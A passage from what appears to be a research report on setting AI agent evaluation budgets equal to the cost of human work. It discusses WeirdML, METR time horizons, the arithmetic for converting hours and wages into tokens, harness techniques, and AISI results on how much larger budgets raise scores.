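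Without that comparison, the gains can't be credited to spending alone, because the agents also had a different harness, free access to the data and the chance to run experiments. Each model worked in its own developer's harness, so the harnesses may explain part of the difference between the 11.5-point and 3.3-point gains. Some submissions also carried over work that the agents had done outside the time limit, which the rules allow. Ihle says it isn't clear that this affected the scores much.

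It may not matter which of these changes helped if the goal is only to learn how well the models can do. A human's $300 also pays for looking at the data and trying things out, so a fair matched test would have to let agents do both. But the source of the gain matters for predicting how well agents would do with $300. If it came from being able to experiment at all, the agents may already have most of it at $5 or $9, whereas if it came from the amount of experimenting, a larger budget should help further.

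### What a larger budget could still add

Ihle gives 92.3% as the known upper bound on the score, which is the average over the 17 tasks of the best score any model has reached on each. Opus 4.7 was 15.9 points below that bound on the regular benchmark and 4.4 points below it as an agent. For GPT-5.5, the gap fell from 7.4 points to 4.0. The remaining gap is mostly on a handful of harder tasks.

The 92.3% combines the single best result on each task from many runs of many models, so it includes some luck. A model can still beat it. GPT-5.5, running as an agent, set a new record on one of the tasks in both of its runs.

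Even a perfect model might not score 100%. In one public task, a program has to predict the winner of a chess game between beginners from the list of moves, after learning from 1,000 games. Half of the games are missing their last move. Always guessing that White won scores about 50%. Ihle thinks getting above 80% is very hard, though he believes a better approach could do it. Saturation on WeirdML may therefore mean an average in the nineties.

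A straight line through the agentic results can't predict scores at $300. Opus 4.7 gained about five points each time its spending doubled. Going from $9 to $300 takes another five doublings, which would add about 25 points and bring the score to well over 100%. The curve therefore has to flatten before $300, but two data points per model aren't enough to show where. They may not even lie on the same curve, since the harness changed between them.

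Nobody seems to have published a WeirdML run at close to matched cost, which would be thousands of dollars per pass. The agentic variant's limit of 20 million tokens was not a matched budget either. At the token mix of the picture-sorting run described earlier, 20 million tokens would cost about $8 on GPT-6 Sol and $38 on GPT-6 Astra. Ihle reports the agents' costs but not their token counts, so it is unclear whether any of them reached the limit or they all stopped on their own before it.

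Newer models have almost caught up with the old records. In July 2026, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first on WeirdML with 88.8%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 87.9%. Later that month, it ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 91.9%. These appear to be scores on the regular benchmark, in which case both models did about as well with five blind submissions as the older models did as agents.

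Claude Fable 5 scored about four points higher on its "Max" setting than on "High". If Max lets the model reason for longer, this is also some evidence about the effect of spending more on the same model and test. It is a cleaner comparison than the agentic variant, where the harness changed too. But the newsletter doesn't give the cost of the runs or the uncertainty in the scores, and the two agentic passes of Opus 4.7 differed by more than four points.

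Claude Fable 5 is now within half a point of Ihle's 92.3% bound, although the bound has probably risen since he calculated it. Becker predicted that a human-scale budget might saturate WeirdML, and this newer model has come close with five replies, which are unlikely to have cost hundreds of dollars. His prediction is now harder to test because scores have little room to improve with a larger budget. A tester could still run an agent on only the few harder tasks, with $300 for each, and compare its scores with the record scores on those tasks.

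## Turning human hours into a token budget

A tester who guesses that a task would take a person three hours and that the person would earn $100 an hour gives the agent a budget of $300. Another tester could just as reasonably guess eight hours at $150 an hour and give it $1,200. Each then has to convert the budget into a limit that the harness can enforce, often a number of tokens, and the average price of a token depends on the model and on how the agent works.

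### The procedure

1. Name the target score and the kind of person who is to reach it, for example 90% on the picture-sorting task and a machine-learning engineer who has never seen the data.
2. Estimate how many hours of work that person needs to reach the target.
3. Multiply the hours by the full cost of an hour of that person's time, including taxes, benefits and equipment as well as pay.
4. Add the cost of the person's experiment compute.
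5. Subtract the cost of the agent's experiment compute.
6. Divide what is left by the average price of the agent's tokens.

If $H(s)$ is the hours needed for target score $s$, $w$ the full hourly cost, $E_H$ and $E_A$ the experiment compute of the human and the agent, and $p$ the average price of a token, the token budget is

$$T = \frac{w\,H(s) + E_H - E_A}{p}$$

The average price weights each kind of token by its share $f$ of the total:

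$$p = f_{\text{output}}\,p_{\text{output}} + f_{\text{fresh}}\,p_{\text{fresh}} + f_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}}$$

The two compute terms often nearly cancel. If a person uses one graphics processor for three hours at $2 an hour and the agent uses one for ten hours, the adjustment lowers the budget by only $14. The adjustment matters more when the agent can rent a lot of hardware. Eight processors at $3 an hour cost $240 over ten hours, which is more than half of a $450 budget.

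The tester rarely knows $E_A$ in advance, because the agent chooses its own experiments. A single dollar budget is safer, with the harness deducting the cost of tokens and processor time as the agent uses them.

### A worked example

Three hours at $150 an hour come to $450, leaving out experiment compute on both sides. Suppose the model costs $4 per million tokens of fresh input and $20 per million of output, and that cached input costs a tenth of the fresh price. Suppose also that 2% of the agent's tokens are output, 8% are fresh input and 90% are cached input. A million tokens then cost $1.08:

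| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| Fresh input | 80,000 | $4.00 | $0.32 |
| Cached input | 900,000 | $0.40 | $0.36 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | $1.08 |

At $1.08 per million tokens, $450 buys about 417 million tokens. Without the cache discount, a million tokens would cost $4.32 and the budget would be about 104 million. A tester who forgets the discount therefore gives the agent only a quarter of the tokens that $450 would buy.

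Both figures are far above the limits that testers usually set. METR researcher David Rein recalled a limit of something like 8 million tokens in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He thought this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person to do one of the longer tasks, and added that caching changes how one should count. At the prices in the table, 8 million tokens cost less than $9.

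The prices of $4 and $20 are assumptions, and they leave out the extra fee that some providers charge for storing text to be re-read. OpenAI's fee adds a quarter to the price of fresh input. With the same fee, the example would cost $1.16 per million tokens and the budget would fall to 388 million. Here is what $450 buys at OpenAI's list prices, with the fee included and the same mix of tokens:

| Model | Fresh input, with storage | Cached input | Output | Average price | Tokens for $450 |
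|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.50 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.58 | 776 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $2.90 | 155 million |

All prices are per million tokens. Because they change often, a tester should take them from the provider's price list on the day of the test and publish the date.

The mix is harder to look up. In the forty-call run at the start of this report, less than 1% of the tokens were output and almost 95% were cached input. At that mix, a million tokens on GPT-6 Sol cost 38 cents instead of 58, and $450 buys about 1.2 billion. A longer run usually has a larger share of cached input, so the average price per token falls as the budget grows, unless the harness shortens the conversation during the run. A few trial runs with the same harness will give a better estimate of the mix than a guess. If the harness can enforce a dollar cap, the tester doesn't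 need to know the mix.

Hours and wages leave the most room for error. These are the budgets at $1.08 per million tokens:

| Human hours | $75 an hour | $150 an hour | $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75, 69 million | $150, 139 million | $250, 231 million |
| 3 | $225, 208 million | $450, 417 million | $750, 694 million |
| 8 | $600, 556 million | $1,200, 1.1 billion | $2,000, 1.9 billion |

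The largest budget is about 27 times the smallest, and "a few hours" of skilled work could mean almost any cell in the table.

### Where the hours come from

The best way to find out how long a task takes people is to time them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, drew on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Even then, 21 of the tasks had no usable timing, so the researchers had to estimate how long they would take. Rein put the cost of timing people on the main set of tasks at between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Longer tasks are even harder to time because they need scarcer specialists, who charge more and fail more often.

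Experts can instead read a task and estimate how long it would take a person. The time bands in SWE-bench Verified are based on such estimates, and Kwa and colleagues checked a few of them by paying contractors to do the tasks. Four tasks that the experts had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times was 32.9 minutes, whereas Kwa and colleagues had assigned the band a geometric midpoint of 3.9 minutes. At $150 an hour, the assigned time gives a budget of about $10, and the measured time gives about $82. In the band from one to four hours, two timed tasks averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

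Six tasks are too few to support a general correction. The experts had also imagined an engineer who already knew the code, but the contractors who were timed didn't know it, which accounts for part of the gap.

Asking people afterwards how long a job took is easy, and the job was real. But people may forget dead ends, or not count the hours they spent thinking about the problem while doing something else. A benchmark's author can also guess the time, as Ihle did for WeirdML, but that is only one person's opinion.

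### Asking models to predict the hours

Ihle couldn't afford to pay people to solve the 17 WeirdML tasks, so he asked the language models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 for time estimates. For each task, each model predicted how long a median AI researcher, working alone and without AI help, would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%.

For each task, he gave the models a full description, the rules for the imagined researcher, and a set of programs that other models had submitted, with the printed output and score of each. Where he had suitable programs, he included one about every ten points across the range of scores. For Shapes (Easy) there were nine, scoring from 20.3% to 98.3%. The models had to describe the main difficulties before giving any figures, and had to give a very long time if a score looked unattainable.

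The predictions differed a lot, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, and Claude Opus 4.5's were usually among the lowest. Budgets based on these predictions differ by the same factor. If one model predicts three hours and another thirty, the tester has to choose between a budget of $450 and one of $4,500.

Ihle also made his own time estimates for three of the tasks before he looked at the models' answers. His were about a third of the models' estimates at the 25% threshold and an eighth at 95%. He is pretty sure that the models guessed too high for the top scores, at least on those three tasks, because a person with weeks or months to spend could get round the problem by simulating data, working out how the author generated it or labelling it by hand. He is less sure that the models were wrong about the low scores.

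Without any human timings, this only compares two sets of guesses. Models' estimates aren't always too high, either. When METR had a model judge the effort behind improvements to a public training program, its estimates were roughly a third below what the contributors remembered.

Ihle used the predicted human hours to calculate time horizons like METR's. He counted each run as a pass or a fail at each of the five thresholds, then fitted a curve of success against predicted hours for each of ten AI models. The time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). When he rescaled the predictions to agree with his own guesses, the doubling time was 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8), but the horizons were 3 to 8 times shorter.

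An error that multiplies everyone's hours by the same factor shifts all the models together, so it doesn't change the trend. Ihle therefore trusts the trend much more than the absolute values. But a matched budget depends on the absolute value. At $150 an hour, 38 hours cost $5,700, while an eighth of those hours would cost about $710.

One of Ihle's checks counts against the lower figures. If human hours were a consistent measure of difficulty for AI, a model's horizon should be about the same whichever threshold he used. For GPT-5, the horizon was shorter at 90% and 95% than at 25% and 50%, and rescaling to his own guesses made the mismatch worse. He doesn't know what to make of this, and he wouldn't be surprised to see a similar mismatch with real human timings. A task that needs one clever idea may take a person as long as a task that needs a lot of routine code, but an AI model would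 presumably find the routine code much easier. So two tasks with the same matched budget may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, even if the hours are right.

### No single price for a graded task

The human cost of a graded task depends on the target score, as in the picture-sorting example, and an error in the hours may depend on it too. Suppose the models predict 3 hours to reach 25% on some task and 80 hours to reach 95%. These figures are invented, but dividing them by 3 and by 8, the factors from Ihle's comparison, shows how far the budgets can spread:

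| Target score | Models' prediction | Budget at $150 an hour | Rescaled prediction | Budget at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 hours | $450 | 1 hour | $150 |
| 95% | 80 hours | $12,000 | 10 hours | $1,500 |

Becker's figure of hundreds of dollars for a WeirdML task falls inside this range, but he doesn't say what score the money should buy.

The tester needs a target for each task, or several targets and a budget for each, because one threshold wouldn't work well for all 17 tasks. The best models routinely score 90% on Shapes (Easy), but that score may be out of reach on the chess task.

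Another approach is to fix the hours and measure the score. For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. Kwa and colleagues then took the average score of those who had worked between seven and nine hours as the target. Nobody had to predict how long a given score would take, and the labour cost was known from the start. At the wage of $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, eight hours cost $1,149. This approach requires people to do the tasks, so it would not have helped Ihle.

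### Whose hour, and at what wage

Kwa and colleagues also timed maintainers and outside contractors on the same handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. At $150 an hour, the matched budget for that fix is $12.50 based on the maintainer's time, or about $200 based on the contractor's.

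A maintainer may earn more per hour than a contractor, but hardly sixteen times more, so the budget still depends on which worker is chosen. Rein's rule for METR's baselines is to use people who would be expected to do such work in the real world, rather than people picked at random. For this fix, that would be the maintainer, so a company deciding whether to give its own small repairs to an agent should use the $12.50 figure.

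The contractor is the better choice for a test of general ability, because an agent is usually new to the code too. Kwa and colleagues found that three models' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four timed comparisons and models that are now old.

Kwa and colleagues got the $143.61 hourly wage by dividing the average salary of a Google engineer at the company's L4 grade by 2,000 working hours. An employer also pays for taxes, benefits and equipment, and some paid hours don't go to project work. If those expenses add 30% to the salary and the engineer spends only 1,600 hours a year on project work, each of those hours costs the employer about $233. Both adjustments are invented for illustration, but the budget should include some adjustment of this kind. A freelancer's rate already covers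 most of these costs, so a tester who starts from that rate shouldn't add them again.

How much the wage matters depends on the claim. At $143.61 an hour, more than 80% of the successful agent runs in the paper cost less than a tenth of what the human's work would have cost. If the true wage were half as high, those runs would still have cost less than a fifth, so the finding that agents spent much less than people holds at any reasonable wage. But halving the wage would also halve the agent's budget, which would change the verdict on an agent that passed with $450 but would have failed with $225.

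### Failed attempts and slow workers

The hours people spend on failed attempts also cost money. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on their main set of tasks and calculated task lengths from those alone. They acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

METR left the failures out partly because it paid bonuses for success, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by giving up and moving to another task. Rein adds that people also failed because they got bored, hit technical problems or didn't know a particular tool, reasons that have little to do with the task itself. He mentions survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can use data from unfinished attempts, but thinks it would require many more attempts per task.

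Those reasons are good ones for a measure of difficulty, but a budget is about cost. If a share $q$ of attempts succeeds, a buyer pays for $(1-q)/q$ failures on average before each success. With $h_s$ hours for a successful attempt and $h_f$ for a failed one, the expected hours per success are

$$H = h_s + \frac{1-q}{q}\,h_f$$

Suppose half of all attempts succeed, a success takes three hours and a failure takes two. Each success then takes an average of five hours, including failed attempts. At $150 an hour, counting the failures raises the budget from $450 to $750. This is the cost-of-pass of Erol and colleagues, applied to a human who often fails. If some of the failures happened only because of how the tester paid people, $750 is too high, and a fair budget is between the two figures.

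The choice of average has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result and predicts AI performance better. But a buyer who hires people without knowing who is fast should expect to pay for the ordinary average. If three people take one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours, which gives a budget of $450, and the ordinary average is four hours and twenty minutes, which gives $650.

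### Learning time

Measured times include some learning, even if the tester doesn't want them to. Kwa and colleagues estimate from recordings of 50 attempts that on the shortest tasks (5 to 15 minutes), people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known.

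Estimates of how long a task takes may leave out the time a person needs to become familiar with the work. The SWE-bench Verified estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. If that took three hours, the first 15-minute repair would take three and a quarter hours in total and cost about $490 instead of $38. If the engineer makes fifty repairs in the same code, the three hours add an average of less than four minutes to each.

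An agent in a benchmark usually starts from nothing on every run and spends tokens rereading the code, so it is fairer to compare it with a newcomer whose learning time counts in full. If the agent may keep notes from one task to the next, the tester should spread the human's learning time over the same tasks.

The time an expert takes on a task doesn't include the years of training behind it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Rein that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it about as fast as most people multiply two two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out of its measure, since AI models already have so much of it. A budget in dollars partly accounts for expertise, because an hour of a scarce specialist's time costs more. A task that takes an expert an hour at $250 gets a larger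 budget than one that takes a junior programmer an hour at $75, even if both are equally easy for the agent.

### A human with AI tools

Most professional programmers now have AI tools, and published baselines differ in whether they allow them. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts on their main tasks if the person had used forbidden AI tools, but people attempting RE-Bench could use them, which may have raised their scores. Ihle's hypothetical researcher has ordinary code completion but no AI.

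If a coding assistant cuts a three-hour task to one hour, the labour in the matched budget falls from $450 to $150, and the human's cost also includes the assistant's bill. An assistant may not save time, however. Rein describes a 2025 METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% on average, though the tools and people's skill with them have changed since.

If the people whose hours set the budget are not allowed to use AI, the budget stays comparable from year to year. It suits a test of whether agents can do what people used to do without AI. A company choosing between an agent and its present staff needs to know what the work costs when staff use their current tools, including any AI assistants. That budget will change with every new assistant. If the assistant uses the same model as the agent, improving the model can help people finish faster and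 so reduce the budget for the agent's test.

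## Getting an agent to use a large budget, and what it gains

An agent whose spending cap is raised from $2 to $450 may still spend about the same amount and get the same score. It may stop because it thinks it has finished, because its conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, or because it keeps giving the same answer. The tester therefore also has to change the harness so that the agent keeps working and makes progress.

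### Why a higher cap may change nothing

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited how many web searches and page visits an agent could make while looking for the answer to a question. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online:

| Searches allowed | Searches used, on average | Cost per question | Correct answers |
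|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. Liu and colleagues report that the agent stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, even though it had room left in its context window. The agents that quit PostTrainBench hours early also left part of their budgets unused.

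An agent that doesn't stop eventually fills its context window, the maximum amount of text its model can read at once. The conversation in the picture-sorting example would fill a window of 200,000 tokens after about 63 calls. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the tokens for those calls would cost about $2. Unless the harness shortens the conversation, the agent can't spend more than that on tokens in one run, however high the cap.

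Agents also repeat themselves. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per run and kept asking for further submissions. They ended a run early if a second model judged that at least three submissions in a row were the same answer. When agents weren't told whether their answers were right, at least 92% of runs ended this way on four of the five benchmarks. A higher limit would have made no difference to those runs. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark on which many runs (34.5%) used all their tokens.

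### Keeping the agent at work

The simplest remedy is to ask the agent to keep working. Each time an agent offered an answer, Liu and colleagues had the harness reply that there was budget left and that the agent should check other sources first. They stopped once the agent had declined five times in a row to use its tools. Accuracy rose and then levelled off again. McFadyen and colleagues used a more neutral message, which asked the agent to consider whether its approach was right and then either refine its answer or try something quite different.

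Asking for more work can also do harm, because the agent may abandon a correct answer. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that models reached a good answer and then made it worse. A harness that asks for more work should therefore save every earlier answer.

The harness can also tell the agent how much budget it has left. After each search, Liu and colleagues added a note with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. With the limit still at 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. With the note and a limit of only 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8%, about the same as with a limit of 100 and no note, and it cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. So at least part of the benefit came from using the budget better rather than using more of it.

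Telling an agent its budget is not always enough to make the agent use it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests on which the new program behaves like the original. Every agent could make up to 1,200 model calls and was told how many remained. In a harness that made a single call to choose each step, GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of the 1,200 calls. Its score stayed near 64% whether the limit was 400 calls or 1,200.

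Dahal and colleagues then separated planning from the rest of the work. In their second harness, a controller reviews the results so far, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the chosen step to other agents. GPT-5.5 used most of its calls in this harness, and its score rose from 64.1% with a limit of 400 calls to 71.5% with a limit of 1,200. But planning also uses calls. With a limit of 400, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% in this harness and 62.7% in the simpler one. Using more calls was also not enough by itself to raise scores much. When the limit rose in the simpler harness, Opus 4.8 went from 376 calls to 768 but gained only 2.6 points.

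Long runs like these also need compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary written by the model. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, which is about the length of the forty-call picture-sorting run when it ends. Those forty calls cost about $1 in tokens. If each summary brought the conversation back to roughly its starting length, $450 would pay for more than 400 stretches of forty calls.

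Compaction loses detail, so an agent may retry a failed approach if its summary leaves out why the approach failed. Dahal and colleagues' second harness passes only a short account of the run from one round of planning to the next, but it reduces this risk by storing the full results where the controller can look them up.

The last remedy within a single run is to allow more than one submission. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 per run, under two conditions. Without feedback, the agent learned only that the harness had saved its answer. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct one. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the first submission, with a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right:

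| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 in both conditions |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 without feedback, 5 with |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 in both conditions |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 without feedback, 3 with |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 without feedback, 13 with |

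Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields, because an agent that knows its answer is wrong can try another. The effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically significant only on that benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

### Fifty attempts at $9 each

A tester can also divide the money among separate attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance $p$ of success, the earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each $9 attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, which together cost $450.

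This works only if $9 is enough for an attempt to have a chance. When a tester splits a budget $B$ evenly, the success rate of each attempt depends on its share of the money:

$$P(B,k) = 1-\bigl(1-p(B/k)\bigr)^k$$

If an attempt needs at least $20 to succeed, a $450 budget split into fifty $9 attempts will produce no successes, while the same budget split into twenty $22.50 attempts might do well.

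McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget. At the highest limits they tested, the ten runs solved more on every benchmark. On benchmarks where the agent only has to write an answer, the gain was 28 percentage points (HealthBench) and 19 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On benchmarks where the agent needs many steps, it was 6 points (Terminal-Bench) and 3 points (FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro). Splitting the budget began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

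The advantage of separate attempts was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose an agent solves one of ten tasks half the time and never solves the other nine. With fifty attempts per task, it solves only 10% of the tasks, but the formula predicts 92% from its average success rate of 5%. A tester who puts an average success rate into the formula will usually overestimate how much repeated attempts help.

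### Something has to pick the winner

Fifty attempts produce fifty answers, and a buyer needs one. Picking at random succeeds 5% of the time, exactly as often as making a single attempt. The 92% applies only if something can recognise the right answer. Dahal and colleagues write this as a product:

$$P(\text{right answer submitted}) = P(\text{right answer found}) \times P(\text{it is chosen, once found})$$

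For some tasks, a program can do the choosing. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a good set of tests rejects most faulty software. But even a small error rate matters when most attempts are wrong. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer that passes. The checker accepts any given attempt with probability $q = p + (1-p)f$, so the chance of submitting a right answer is

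$$\frac{p}{q}\bigl(1-(1-q)^k\bigr)$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 50$, the results are:

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance of submitting a right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 51% |
| All | 5% |

A model can also act as the checker, with mixed results. Dahal and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate its confidence in its own proofs of olympiad problems. When one proof was right and another wrong, the model rated the right one higher about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When the controller reviewed the proofs, it ranked them correctly 88% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a model chose among answers and recovered much of the possible gain on some benchmarks.

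A tester can also use the test's own scoring to pick the best attempt, but this gives the agent help that a buyer may not be able to provide. WeirdML allows some of this help by counting the best of a run's five submissions. A tester who makes fifty runs and keeps the best score is using the hidden answers to choose from up to 250 submissions, instead of the five the test allows.

To stay within the limit of five submissions, the agent must choose five of its fifty programs before it sees any score. If each program has a 5% chance of being good enough and the agent chooses at random, at least one of the five will be good enough 23% of the time. The agent can do better by holding back some of the labelled training data and testing its programs on that. With 200 examples held back, the measured accuracy of a program that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 3 points. That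 is precise enough to tell a 60% program from a 90% one, but not an 88% program from a 90% one. A large budget could therefore help on WeirdML even with that limit, as long as the agent can run its own tests first.

### Larger budgets on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have the broadest data on what larger budgets gain. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model made five runs with feedback and five without on every task, almost 24,000 runs in total. All runs used the same simple harness with compaction, the neutral request to continue and repeated submissions. They also analysed earlier data from two sets of cyber tasks, with ten models on one and five on the other.

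The table compares scores at the usual published limit with scores at the highest limit tested. Where published limits vary, the gain is measured from the largest:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Highest limit tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
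| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The figures after the ± sign appear to show the variation between models. For the two large gains, this variation is almost as big as the gain itself, so some models improved a lot and others very little. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

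Both large gains should be read with some caution. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam includes runs in which the agent learned whether each answer was right, feedback that a person taking an exam would not get. Without that feedback, the gain was 8.3 points.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the highest limit was more than 600 times as large. The agent has no tools on this benchmark and nothing to test its answer against, so it has little use for a larger budget.

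### The small gains in software engineering

Becker's argument depends on agents scoring higher when they spend more. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the largest usual limit added 0.3 points. That benchmark tests agents on repairing real software, which is much closer to paid human work than answering exam questions. The result contradicts the general claim that spending more raises scores on engineering benchmarks.

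Budgets may still matter in software engineering despite these small gains, partly because the comparison starts from such a large budget. For SWE-Bench Pro, the gain is measured from 16 million tokens, while some published tests stop at about half a million. For Terminal-Bench, 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks probably stop much nearer to one million tokens.

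AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post about the same research, measures from that lower point. It reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, a tester who uses the lower limits would miss much more of the agent's performance than the table suggests.

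Most SWE-Bench Pro runs also never used the extra tokens. With feedback, 69% of runs ended with a correct answer, 31% ended because the agent was repeating itself, and only 0.3% reached the limit. The flat curve shows that this harness made little use of a larger allowance, so it can't be used to estimate what another 14 million tokens of productive work would achieve. Dahal and colleagues found a similarly flat curve for GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, and it began to rise when they changed the harness. On Terminal-Bench, many runs reached the limit, where all six models were still improving by more than one point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

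Finally, repeated submissions added 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over the two conditions. Almost all published tests that state a rule allow only one submission. The 12.7 points gained without feedback are the more useful figure, because the agent received only a request to reconsider. McFadyen and colleagues note that models on this benchmark settled on correct answers and kept them, so a buyer who took the last answer should get most of the benefit. The gain may be a somewhat high estimate of what a second look adds, since an agent that expects more chances may be less careful with its first submission.

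On SWE-Bench Pro, a tester with more money to spend should first let the agent check and revise its work, and only then consider raising the token limit, which is already 16 million.

### Cyber tasks

Larger budgets have helped more consistently in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much higher limits, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They conclude that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

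In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. At the $1.08 per million tokens used earlier, $450 buys 417 million tokens, which is about three doublings from 50 million. If the trend continued that far, the success rate would rise by about another 16 points.

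Success on these tasks is easy to recognise, since the agent either obtains a hidden piece of text or doesn't. That may be why extra attempts and corrections help. AISI warns that the finding may not apply to other fields and mentions METR results suggesting it doesn't hold for all software tasks. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

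A larger budget also raises estimates of the length of tasks that agents can handle. AISI measures how long humans take on cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this time rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

A buyer would still want a spending limit, and Irregular proposes choosing one by looking at cost per success, the cost-of-pass described earlier. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit that minimizes cost per success is a sensible one for getting work done cheaply, but a tester who wants to know what an agent can do at all may have to exceed it.

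### $300 for each open problem

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark sets its limit in dollars. It consists of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or took an interest in. The agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so nobody has to guess which attempts succeeded.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none, and every failed attempt ran out of budget.

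In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave these agents many of the aids described above, including a tool that reports the remaining time and tokens, memory that persists during the run, and the ability to delegate work to other agents. The delegating harness had made no difference to accuracy on another set of open conjectures, but they included it because future models might use it better.

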